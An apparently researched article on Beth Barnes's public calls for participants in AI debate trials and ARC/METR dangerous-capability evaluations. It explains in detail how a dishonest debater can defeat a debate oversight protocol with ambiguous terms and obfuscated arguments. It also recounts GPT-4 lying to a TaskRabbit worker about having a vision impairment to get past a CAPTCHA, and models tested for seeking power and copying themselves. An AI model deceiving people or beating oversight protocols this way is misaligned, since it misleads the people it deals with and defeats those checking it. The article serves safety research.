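# Beth Barnes's public calls for human participants in debate and evaluation research

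## Beth Barnes and the use of people as stand-ins for AI in debate research

Beth Barnes is an AI safety researcher and the founder and chief executive of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR studies the most advanced AI systems to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Barnes has used public forums several times to recruit outsiders for her experiments. In 2020 she looked for people who could win debates while defending wrong answers, in 2022 she looked for paid contractors to probe language models, and in 2023 METR offered bounties for test tasks. The practice began with a set of trials at OpenAI in 2019, in which people played the part of AI systems that nobody could build yet.

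Before joining OpenAI, Barnes was research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, Shane Legg, and worked on forecasting progress in deep learning. At OpenAI, according to METR's profile page *Beth Barnes*, she helped develop safety targets, evaluated ways of supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check, and examined code-writing models for misalignment before their release. She then moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit run by her former OpenAI colleague Paul Christiano. METR began there as ARC Evals, according to its profile page *Paul Christiano*, and was founded in 2023, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). Barnes still does research, and contributed to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report on how far public models could speed up AI research.

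### The debate proposal

One common way to train an AI system is to have people rate what it does and reward it for high ratings. This works only as far as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Writeup*, an early 2020 account of the OpenAI trials by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, mentions an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the two-dimensional video clip that the evaluators saw. This problem should get worse as systems know more that their raters don't.

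*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed getting around the problem by having two AI agents debate before a human judge. The agents give rival answers to a question and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the agents learn by playing against copies of themselves.

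Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first has no answer, so Bali wins. The judge did not need to know anything about passports beforehand. If both agents are good at picking their strongest arguments, this exchange is also evidence about all the others they could have had.

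Theory gives some support to this hope. Irving and colleagues considered a judge that is a computer program able to do only a modest (polynomial) amount of work. They showed that two perfect debaters can lead this judge to the right answer on any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the set of problems the judge could solve alone. But the theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never gets confused. It doesn't show whether the argument a real person finds most convincing is also the true one, which depends on how people judge arguments. Irving and Askell's intuition was that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it, so that a strong judge reasons better with its help and a biased judge does worse. The wider question is still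 open, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out the assumptions and further research that debate would need to work.

### Why the debaters were people

Irving and Askell suggested leaving machine learning out of the experiments and having people play the AI agents. Much safety research at the time used video games and other simple tasks, which don't involve the difficulties of judging a subtle argument in plain language. In an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Barnes later described her work as "having humans that basically pretend to be the models". Debate is also practical to test with people because it requires few of them. Some rival proposals split a question into a tree of sub-questions and give each one to somebody who cannot see the rest, so a tree of 30 parts takes 30 people, while a debate follows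 a single path through the tree and takes three.

The argument that such experiments bear on AI is that human experts can face the same incentives as a model. A physicist who is paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson has a reason to be lazy and wrong. So does a model that knows more physics than its supervisors and is rewarded according to their impressions. If someone finds rules that let laypeople reliably get correct answers from experts, those rules could be tried in training AI. If nobody can, training a model that knows more than its supervisors should be hard too.

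Tests with human debaters are better at exposing flaws in a set of rules than at showing that the rules would work for AI. If a person can win dishonestly, a cleverer AI probably could too, but rules that no person can beat might still fail against a debater of more than human skill. The OpenAI team conceded this limitation. Barnes told Filan that she did not expect strong assurance from such tests, but hoped at least for principled reasons why a given rule blocks a whole class of dishonest strategies.

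### The 2019 trials

The main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, and they hired contractors to take part in the debates. (One contractor they thank, Chris Painter, has the same name as METR's president.) Each debate had two debaters who understood the question and a judge who did not. The honest debater defended the right answer, while the dishonest debater tried to win with a clearly worse one.

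The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require a grasp of concepts and little calculation. One problem is whether the water level will rise, fall or stay the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water, the meltwater fills exactly that space, and the air weighs almost nothing. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, but preferred physics because the concepts themselves confuse the judge.

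Usable questions were hard to find. They had to be questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument could settle. A question about the odd behaviour of slinkies failed because videos show what happens, but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation of why. Other questions failed when someone building the dishonest case noticed that it was quite reasonable.

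The team first planned a conventional experiment. Debaters would alternate free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, would judge a large number of transcripts. The researchers would compare the judges' accuracy with two baselines, their accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading one explanation, which might be for the right or the wrong answer. The Mechanical Turk workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

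After that result, the team dropped the baselines and set a target: judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. A modest improvement over a baseline would probably have been publishable, but a skilled liar could still win a good share of debates, and a training process that rewards winning would push models towards those debates. The researchers needed honesty to have a systematic advantage. The target was also much quicker to check than a statistical comparison, so they could change the rules more often. They added a softer standard, that dishonest answers should *feel* fundamentally disadvantaged to everyone involved. A team testing its own rules could fool itself about whether it had met that standard.

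Free-text debates failed mostly because nothing forced the dishonest debater to answer. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater claimed not to understand what "varying" meant and stalled by asking a new question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. A dishonest debater could also frame the problem misleadingly and then say only true things within that frame, which left the honest debater attacking a coherent story without presenting one of their own.

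### Short claims and one disputed point

By the end of 2019 the team had settled on a much more rigid game. A round goes like this:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims and, together with the statement they support, may not exceed 250 characters.
2. Both write objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
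4. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round. The team let the dishonest debater choose which, so as to test the rules under bad conditions.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate has reached its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

The judge assumes that one debater is completely honest, so any claim both debaters accept counts as true, and a debater caught lying loses.

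Barnes and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate how a debate narrows to a claim the judge can check. The dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. That total requires a false count in some part of the range, so the debater claims that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are four, and the next round addresses only that disagreement. The dishonest debater then has to claim that there are two primes between 5 and 10. A judge who could not have assessed the original question can check this claim, since 7 is the only prime between them.

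If "between" includes 5, then 5 and 7 both qualify, and the false total still adds up because 5 counts twice, once in each half of the range. The honest debater can ask whether 5 is included, but in physics debates, with a 250-character limit and a judge who didn't know the concepts, the same trick of using an ambiguous word was very hard to stop.

### The iceberg and cross-examination

One dishonest debater made a two-step argument about an iceberg with an air bubble inside. The first step was that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases. The second was that if its displacement increases, the water in the tub spills over.

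"The iceberg" can mean the ice together with the air inside it, or only the ice. The ice displaces more water as it sinks, but the escaping air no longer takes up space below the waterline, so the total displacement stays the same and no water spills. Each step of the argument is true on one reading, but no single reading makes both true. If the honest debater attacks the first step, the dishonest debater claims to have meant only the ice, and if the honest debater attacks the second, the dishonest debater claims to have meant the whole object. The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge, which might sometimes work, but the team found it unreliable in practice.

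The team added cross-examination to stop this. A debater may question an earlier copy of the opponent, who has just written the disputed claim and does not know how the debate continued. Here the honest debater asks whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the second step, because more displacement by the ice does not imply more in total. If the copy includes the air, the first step is false, since the air doesn't sink. The honest debater can also put the question to several copies and show the judge any contradictions in their answers. The judge spends no time on these exchanges until a debater quotes them.

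A copy might also refuse to give a straight answer. The team only hoped that the honest debater could then rephrase the question and quote the evasion as evidence of bad faith. Cross-examination has stronger support in theory than in practice. With it, perfect debaters can settle problems in the class NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. Barnes and colleagues write that the rule "seems to help in practice" but give no win rates from their trials, so the practical evidence consists of worked examples like the iceberg. They also suspected that the game has no stable best strategy, which could cause problems in training.

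People can't be copied as easily as software agents, so the team needed substitutes for copying, one of which was backtracking. When a cross-examination answer surprises a debater, the two debaters return to the round the question was about, the opponent commits to an answer, and they replay the debate from there. If a debate ends without backtracking, each side could predict the other's answers, which is equivalent to both sides having committed to their answers in advance. The method depends on good faith, because a losing debater could backtrack forever.

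The other substitute used teams of two, with one member of each team out of the room. A debater who suspects a tailored answer can challenge it. The opponent's partner then comes in, sees the debate only up to the point in question, and gives a new answer. The challenger's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, then guesses which answer came from the opponent's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for the challenger's team. The researchers had not tested this, and a commenter soon pointed out a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should challenge even if it suspects nothing.

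### When outsiders come in

The team developed these rules by running debates and checking whether the honest debater won. If not, they identified the failure with a clear example or some theory, designed a new mechanism to counter it, turned that into rules people could follow in practice, and repeated the process. If the honest debater won reliably, the next step was to find ways to make the rules fail, through more debates, harder questions, deliberate attacks by people inside and outside the team, and perhaps a bounty.

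In late 2019 the work was mostly internal, because the rules still had many failures that were easy to find, and paying strangers to find them made little sense. In one debate Barnes played both sides herself. The process would have been useful whether it ended with rules that survived the most devious dishonest debaters or with a question on which a dishonest strategy reliably won. The second result would have been a warning about judging AI systems that know more than people do. Barnes's 2020 call for dishonest debaters was part of the stage of attacking the rules. The problem that came to dominate that stage, long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate, was already on the team's list.

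Barnes had stopped working on debate by April 2021. Her later calls for participants, beginning with ARC's evaluation project, were for capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do rather than what it tends to do. Barnes told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that evaluators start with a specific story of how an AI could cause serious harm, identify what the model would have to do along the way, and turn those activities into tasks they can run repeatedly.

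## The 2020 call for people to win debates dishonestly

By August 2020, Barnes thought the debate rules were ready for outsiders to test. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, she asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, to play the dishonest debater and beat opponents her team had trained in the honest role. GreaterWrong, which also carries the forum's posts, dates the request to 19 August.

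The debates were meant to test the claim that the honest debater should win if they understand why their answer is better and have practised the honest strategy a bit. A dishonest debater who beats a confused or unpractised opponent therefore shows little about the rules, so applicants would face trained opponents.

Most of the questions were harder problems from the early sections of *Thinking Physics*, and a few were puzzles in probability and statistics. Debaters would use a web interface that Barnes called "slightly janky". Judges would have five minutes to decide the last round, half the time allowed in the team's 2019 target.

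### The people she wanted

Applicants had to know enough physics to understand the questions and be very good at argument and deception. Barnes also wanted people who believed that some dishonest strategy should win these debates, and who would compete hard in them but cooperate in working out the rules of the test. Applicants had to be free during the day, Pacific time.

Barnes did not explain why she wanted people who expected her protocol to fail. A possible reason is that they would probably look for a weakness longer than people who already thought the rules were sound. The claim being tested covers every dishonest strategy, including ones nobody has thought of. One strategy that wins reliably would refute it, but even a hundred losses by people who weren't trying very hard would add little support.

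Requiring sceptics to cooperate keeps them focused on testing debate itself. A debater who wins through a bug in the interface or a loophole in the instructions has found a fault in the experiment and may have learned nothing about debate. Barnes expected the first few volunteers to find mostly such faults, so she planned a small pilot and a round of repairs. If the debate rules themselves still looked sound after that, the team would probably make the test more hostile, for example by bringing in more people or offering prizes for dishonest wins.

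Debaters sometimes couldn't tell what a physics problem meant, so they argued about its wording. To fix this, the team added a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than a judge and answered questions about the wording without seeing the debate or the answer.

Barnes offered the deceivers no pay at first, but asked to hear from people who would take part only for pay or prizes. In an edit to the post, she added a job for trained honest debaters at $30 an hour. It would ideally take at least five hours a week for at least two months, a minimum of about 43 hours and $1,300. The different terms fit the work, since a deceiver might need only an afternoon and one good trick, while the honest debaters needed practice before any result meant much.

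The call drew few public comments. One commenter called it "one of my favorite job requirements ever", and another thought it sounded fun but didn't expect to have time. Applicants could also write to Barnes privately, so the comments don't show how many people applied.

### Choosing the judges

A dishonest win means little if the judge wasn't paying attention. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 account of the results, reports that untested online workers judged badly, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team therefore wrote a short test of attention and critical reasoning and paired it with a physics quiz much easier than the debate questions. They accepted people who got all five reasoning questions right and at least one of the easy physics questions *wrong*.

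The physics requirement excluded people who might already know the answer, because the team wanted judges who could follow an argument but still needed it to decide. The sources differ on where these judges were recruited. Barnes named Mechanical Turk in the August post and again in 2021, while the December account lists Positly, another service for recruiting study participants.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

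By December the team had fixes for several dishonest tactics, including ambiguity, which cross-examination was meant to stop, but had none for obfuscated arguments. In these, a long chain of reasoning leads to a wrong answer, and both debaters know the answer is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault.

Barnes and Christiano show how to build one in formal logic. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a claim F, which is false. They pick a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has about a 50% chance of being true. They then assert two things:

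- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together, A and "if A, then F" imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false. If A is true, the false claim is "if A, then F". Otherwise it is A, since logicians count an "if" statement with a false premise as true. The honest debater knows that one claim is false but can't say which without knowing whether A is true.

The dishonest debater can now defend both A and "if A, then F" in the same way. To defend A, they pick another 50% statement, B, and claim that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B.

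Each round of splitting therefore doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one. After twenty rounds there are more than a million claims, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000.

The honest debater in the prime-number debate had an easier task because they knew at each step which half of the range contained the false count. A debater who knows this can find one false claim among 1,024 in ten choices, while one who has to guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. By then the rules also made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to pursue, on the assumption that an honest debater would earn it back on reaching the false claim. Against an obfuscated argument, the honest debater keeps losing points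 and usually doesn't reach it.

An arbitrary sub-claim A would look suspicious in a real debate. Barnes and Christiano's method for physics questions is to choose a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, is probably true if the dishonest answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The dishonest debater argues for the sub-claim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. Barnes and Christiano drew up argument trees of this kind for the iceberg problem, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, the method worked for every physics question they had been studying.

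A judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones are often long too. When the team began to write out two honest arguments in full, each reached about 30 steps before it was half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge hears one debater say that it is sound and the other say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

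A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough. A physicist who has solved many problems may correctly sense that an approach is needlessly messy, but find this hard to justify to somebody who has never solved such a problem.

The finding also weakened the theoretical case for debate. The proofs that debate could settle enormous problems assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources. A debater who can write out and check a whole argument hardly needs a debate, because they could submit all of it and a model trained to imitate the human judge could check every step.

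Geoffrey Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such a situation on purpose, in a way that was hard to tell from honest play.

### The evidence behind the finding

*Debate update* omits win rates and the numbers of debates and participants. It also omits how often screened judges picked the right answer, so readers can't compare the result with the team's 90% target. The published evidence consists of the logical construction, the physics trees and some sample debates. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments, Barnes replied, "Not systematically".

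There is also no evidence that someone recruited through the August post discovered the problem. Barnes and Christiano thank several people who took part in many debates, and name four contractors, but they don't say how any of them joined. They also don't say whether the planned pilot took place or the team ever offered prizes. In April 2021, Barnes told Filan that the researchers had come up with a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them", and judged that a person with practice could get good at producing them. This suggests that the researchers made many of the examples themselves.

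In the same interview, she said the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works, and that others should not necessarily believe it on this evidence. She was still pessimistic. She could sometimes tell that an argument looked fishy in mechanics, which she knew fairly well, but in quantum physics she would have had no idea.

Later researchers have sometimes stated the finding more strongly. Buhl and colleagues treat obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to reproduce what a full examination of the argument would show. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in Barnes's experiments, and infer that debaters are likely to come to use it in some settings. The logical construction is sound and needs no experiment, and Barnes and Christiano reported serious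 trouble in human debates. But they published no measurement of how often a person can win this way against a well-prepared opponent.

Barnes told Filan she would like someone to test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. But she thought that even if they could, the result might not convince her, because people don't normally make obfuscated arguments and might be bad at it, while a model trained on debate could become very good at it.

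The team itself moved on to the question of how supervisors could trust what a model has learned from patterns in its training data when no step-by-step justification is short enough to debate. Barnes and Christiano thought theory or machine-learning experiments would probably be more useful for this question than more trials with people.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed new rules that remove the benefit of hiding a flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks one part and labels its probability too high, too low or about right, and the process repeats on that part.

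In each round of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the judge checks whether the estimator's probabilities for the parts of a claim are consistent with its earlier probability for the whole. The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of a mismatch and loses as many for a wrong prediction. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. The stakes more than double each round, so an honest prover who finally exposes a false estimate wins back all the points it lost earlier.

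In the logic example, the estimator can say that A has a 50% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know whether A is true either, so if it claims that 50% is too high or too low, it is as likely to be wrong as right and gains nothing on average. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always prevent the prover from gaining on average, using not much more computation than the prover does.

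The cost falls on honest arguments. Take a proof with 100 steps, all of which have to be right. An estimator that gives each step a 99% chance is off by only one percentage point per step, but if the errors are independent the whole proof comes out at about 37%. The prover can't point to any one estimate that is badly wrong. The new rules therefore work for honest provers only when their arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't overturn the conclusion. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence can meet this condition. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects a true claim along with the false ones. (The first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the researchers corrected. The July 2026 version includes the correction.)

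In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's June 2025 post, Barnes said she was "really impressed" by the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and expected it to change, but the July 2026 version kept it. When Jacob Pfau, one of Buhl's co-authors, asked why she wasn't more persuaded, she answered that the protocol did not solve the examples she had originally given. The difficulty in 2020 had been telling good long arguments from bad ones, and a protocol that rejects both is safe but does not distinguish between them.

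She also conceded more about her own trials than she had in 2021. She said her recipe for building obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim, and the honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics, since they could have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. The tactics matter because her 2020 test depended on honest debaters who knew how to debate well. If their training taught them a fragile style of argument, some of their difficulties came from that style rather than from the rules of the debate.

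For future experiments, Barnes wanted well-trained, better-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate, and she wanted to require that they reach the correct answer very reliably. She argued that if researchers aim only for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline, they need many participants, so each debate has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed that her high bar had set her experiments apart from some later ones, which he thought had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments.

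### Later experiments with human judges

The largest recent study used a design close to the one Barnes argued against. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with a total of 507 people recruited online. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser that might be defending the wrong answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance variation.

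This is decent evidence that reading both sides helps people who start out misinformed, as about half of these judges did by design. But the result falls well short of Barnes's standard, since more than four in ten judges still chose the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues got their best result, 65.3%, by combining several judges' votes and giving confident judges more weight. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used disputed claims about COVID-19, human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate.

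Carro's experiments can't settle the question about obfuscation. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, which left little room for a long argument with one hidden mistake, and the format had no procedure for narrowing the debate to a disputed step. The researchers also had not trained the models to win debates.

Recent evidence also gives more reason to doubt that human deceivers can adequately substitute for AI ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The result doesn't directly apply to debate, because persuading someone in conversation is easier than beating an informed opponent under strict rules.

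Research on the original problem continues. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has invited new human studies of debate and cites Barnes's trials as an example of how such studies can expose flaws in a protocol. It recommends first running small trial experiments to improve the design. AISI has also asked researchers to build a set of debate questions on which a dishonest AI could successfully use obfuscated arguments.

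## The 2022 call for contractors to test what language models could do

In the debate trials, people had played the part of AI systems. By 2022 language models could attempt open-ended tasks themselves, and Barnes's next public call asked people to simulate the model's environment. On 19 July 2022, now at ARC, she posted *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. She wanted 3 to 10 contractors to join the 3 or 4 contractors and interns she already had. The group would study how close current models were to being able to seek power successfully, which meant things like making money and running copies of themselves on rented computers.

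Barnes offered $50 an hour, compared with $30 for the honest debaters in 2020, and asked for at least 20 hours a week. She thought the work would probably last at least two months, and possibly much longer. A contractor working the minimum hours would earn $1,000 a week, or about $8,700 over two months. The team was based in Berkeley, but contractors could work remotely.

The job could also lead to a permanent one, as Barnes expected to hire one to three people full-time in the next few months. She thought contract work would show who was suited, because she spent a fairly large part of her own time interacting with models. She commented ten days after the post that she was still looking for people, and she was still looking on 9 September, more than seven weeks after the post. She didn't say whether too few suitable people had applied or the project had grown.

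### What the contractors did

Much of the work resembled running a text-based game, in which the player types an action and the program describes what happens next. The model was the player, trying to gain money and copy itself, and a contractor wrote the replies. If the model tried to rent a server, the contractor had to work out what a real hosting company would do. Barnes wanted people who were reasonably good with computers, though somebody who wasn't could work with another contractor. Knowledge of hacking or social engineering (tricking people into giving access) was especially useful.

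Contractors also wrote good actions of their own, judged the actions the model suggested, and explained their judgements.

The remaining job was to argue where models would fail. Contractors looked for steps that a model seeking power could not avoid and that current models could not do, whatever prompt or supporting software they had. They then tried to refute their own findings by considering whether the model could get around the step, or could do it with a better prompt, an automated helper or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

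If a model cannot do one essential step, the whole plan fails, so finding such a step would be reassuring. But showing that a model cannot do a step means showing that no prompt would get it to succeed. Like the 2020 claim that no dishonest strategy could reliably win, this is hard to establish because it rules out every possible attempt, and Barnes again wanted people to try to disprove it.

A later test of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, shows how a model can get around a step it cannot do itself. The interviewer in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 conversation with Barnes in the magazine *Asterisk*, recounts that the model could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It turned to a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Anyone who had listed CAPTCHAs as an insurmountable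 step would have been wrong.

### One step in the interface

The team built a web interface that broke each task into steps. It worked with models such as OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which came out before ChatGPT. A step went roughly like this:

1. The model generates several options for the next action.
2. Contractors rate the options and can add their own.
3. A person or the model chooses one.
4. A contractor simulates the result, or a script runs the action.
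5. Contractors tag the step with the ability or difficulty it shows.

In an invented example, the model has to earn $20 by proofreading. The contractor, playing a job website, describes an advertisement for someone to proofread a cake recipe. The model proposes three options: reading the terms, applying immediately, or reporting that it has earned $20. The contractor gives the report the lowest rating because nobody has paid the model, and adds the option of checking whether applicants need an account. If the contractor chooses that option, they have to decide what the website requires. They might tag the step to show that the model made up a result and didn't consider whether it needed an account.

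A model could also delegate part of a task to another copy of itself. The interface displayed the resulting tree of tasks so the team could see which parts the models did well and which they struggled with. Copies of a real model could do the parts that would each have needed a separate person in 2019.

### Why the tests needed people

Barnes's 2022 post did not explain why people had to do all this, so the reasons have to be inferred, mostly from her later descriptions of the work. One is that models had few working tools. Barnes told *Asterisk* that even when ARC tested GPT-4, it had no good way to connect the model to the internet, so a person acted as its browser, clicking on things and describing pages at the model's request. The team didn't think this affected its conclusions much, because it was fairly confident that models would soon be able to browse. By June 2023, ChatGPT had plug-ins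 for this.

Acting in the real world also carried risks. A model trying to gain money might attempt fraud, and researchers can't let it defraud a real person to test whether it can. ARC Evals said in 2023 that it ran the model's actions if they were safe and legal, and had a person simulate the results if they could do harm or would take too long. For example, when the model emailed a target, a researcher received the email and replied according to the experiment's instructions.

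People could also help find out whether a model had failed because it lacked an ability or only because it had a poor prompt. When a model got stuck, ARC's team at first added an action written by a person. They then noticed that prompting the model with a question like "Am I confused?" was often enough to get it unstuck. Without that discovery, they could have mistaken a poor prompt for a limit of the model.

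This work, called elicitation, tries to get a model to perform as well as it can. In the GPT-4 tests, Barnes's team sometimes had a person choose the most promising of several options or correct one kind of mistake, such as an invented fact. If the model then succeeded, the mistake had been the obstacle, but if it still failed, it might have a deeper problem with reasoning. The team used some of these methods, which Barnes called hacks, because it could not fine-tune the model at the time.

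### Whose ability the tests measured

A person who only picks from a model's suggestions can still greatly increase how often the model succeeds. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each suggestion has a 50% chance of being good, and one bad action ruins the attempt. On its own, the model finishes about one attempt in a million. If it instead makes four independent suggestions at every step, and a person always recognises a good one, at least one of the four is good about 94% of the time, so together they finish more than a quarter of attempts.

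This matters less if the aim is an upper bound, which is how Barnes described the selection of options in the GPT-4 tests. A model that fails even with a capable helper probably can't do the task alone. A success shows that the model could supply the right actions, but leaves open whether it could have recognised them. The bound also depends on the helper's skill, because a contractor who knows little about hacking may reject the one suggestion that would have worked.

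The same contractor could also simulate the world badly. When playing a website, they might make the test too easy by letting a model open an account when a real site would have blocked it as a bot. They might also make the test too hard because they don't know that a certain approach works. Two contractors might respond differently to the same action, so differences between two models' results could partly reflect differences between the contractors.

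Real tools don't remove all of these errors. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that researchers might check that a task is possible on a laptop, then run the model from a data centre, where a website's bot detection makes the task impossible. A team can fix a fault like that and rerun exactly the same test, but tests that involve people are slow and expensive, she said, and each repeat needs new people. METR later adopted a rule against tasks that people have to simulate.

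In 2022 human simulation still had a practical advantage: a person can respond to any action a model can describe, while a programmed environment can handle only the actions its builders programmed. Simulation was probably a good way for a small team to explore when it didn't yet know which tasks mattered, but a poor way to produce a measurement that others could check.

### The people who took part

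The few public comments on the post were enthusiastic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wrote that he was "very excited about this project/agenda". Another commenter thought this kind of work should be the main focus of AI safety. The commenter said that theoretical arguments about future systems alienated people in the industry, while getting a real model to do something nasty on camera would give safety research the same experimental basis as the rest of the field.

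A third commenter, Nathan Helm-Burger, had a grant to move his career into AI safety and offered to work full-time for a couple of weeks without pay. He later edited his comment to say that he had taken part and been paid, "but only briefly". He said he had been too distracted by thinking and talking about how to improve the process, and about what the work meant for the world, to be much use at the tasks. He found the experience useful, but thought he had helped Barnes less than he had hoped.

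Barnes quoted a much happier intern in the post, who compared the work to being a zoologist studying an alien species and said it became more interesting over time. The intern also said that the team found better ways to do things almost every day, so it can't have been against suggestions in general. Barnes chose this testimonial for an advertisement, and Helm-Burger is only one person. Still, his account suggests that recruiting from a forum like this one can be difficult, because people who come out of concern for the future of AI may not want to spend 20 hours a week rating a model's next action.

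One worry about the project is that coaxing models into planning crimes could help models, or other people, commit them. The team replied that it is better to see AI systems try to take over while they still can't succeed, and said it would sometimes avoid exploring or publishing a line of work. This is a good answer for the models of 2022, but it gets weaker as models improve. Barnes acknowledged to *Asterisk* that her team might sometimes be the main people training a model for harmful behaviour, and she wanted to use harmless substitutes when that happened. For instance, to test whether safety training removes hidden deception, researchers could train a model to make snide remarks in its hidden reasoning and see whether the remarks disappear. The team was also forming a safety oversight board, which would have to hear the case for an experiment before it went ahead.

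Some participants stayed with Barnes's work for years. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thanked Mihnea Maftei, among others, for taking part in many debates. In 2022 he was working full-time for the evaluations project as a remote "model-interaction contractor", ARC's name for the role. Brian Goodrich, who had written software for an energy-efficiency startup and practised forecasting, was also working full-time in this role. Goodrich co-authored the team's 2023 report on AI agents and, according to METR's page *Brian Goodrich*, joined its technical staff but has since left.

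The Chris Painter whom Barnes and colleagues thanked for the 2019 debates is very probably METR's president, although his METR profile, *Chris Painter*, doesn't mention OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post about exit agreements at the company, listed METR's Chris Painter, then its head of policy, among former OpenAI staff. His name was removed from the post's examples after he reported that he had not signed such an agreement.

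These people's careers show that temporary work on Barnes's experiments could turn into something longer, but they don't show that the public calls recruited them. Painter was taking part in debates before the August 2020 call. No public source establishes how Maftei first joined, and Goodrich may already have been on the team in July 2022.

### From simulated worlds to real tools

ARC published its first account of testing GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023, in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4*. OpenAI and Anthropic had given it access as an outside evaluator, and researchers stayed involved in anything that could be dangerous. The models could not gain resources and evade human oversight on their own. They had some success with parts of that task, such as browsing the internet, getting people to do things for them and making long-term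 plans, but were unreliable. ARC called its testing "insufficient for many reasons".

Barnes gave phishing, in which fake messages trick people into giving up their passwords, as an example of a task a model could describe better than it could perform. When asked to carry out a phishing campaign, the model could list all the steps in some detail. But it approached the task like somebody writing a blog post to warn potential victims, and would send an email linking to a website it hadn't built yet. A person who read only the plan might have judged the model more capable than it was.

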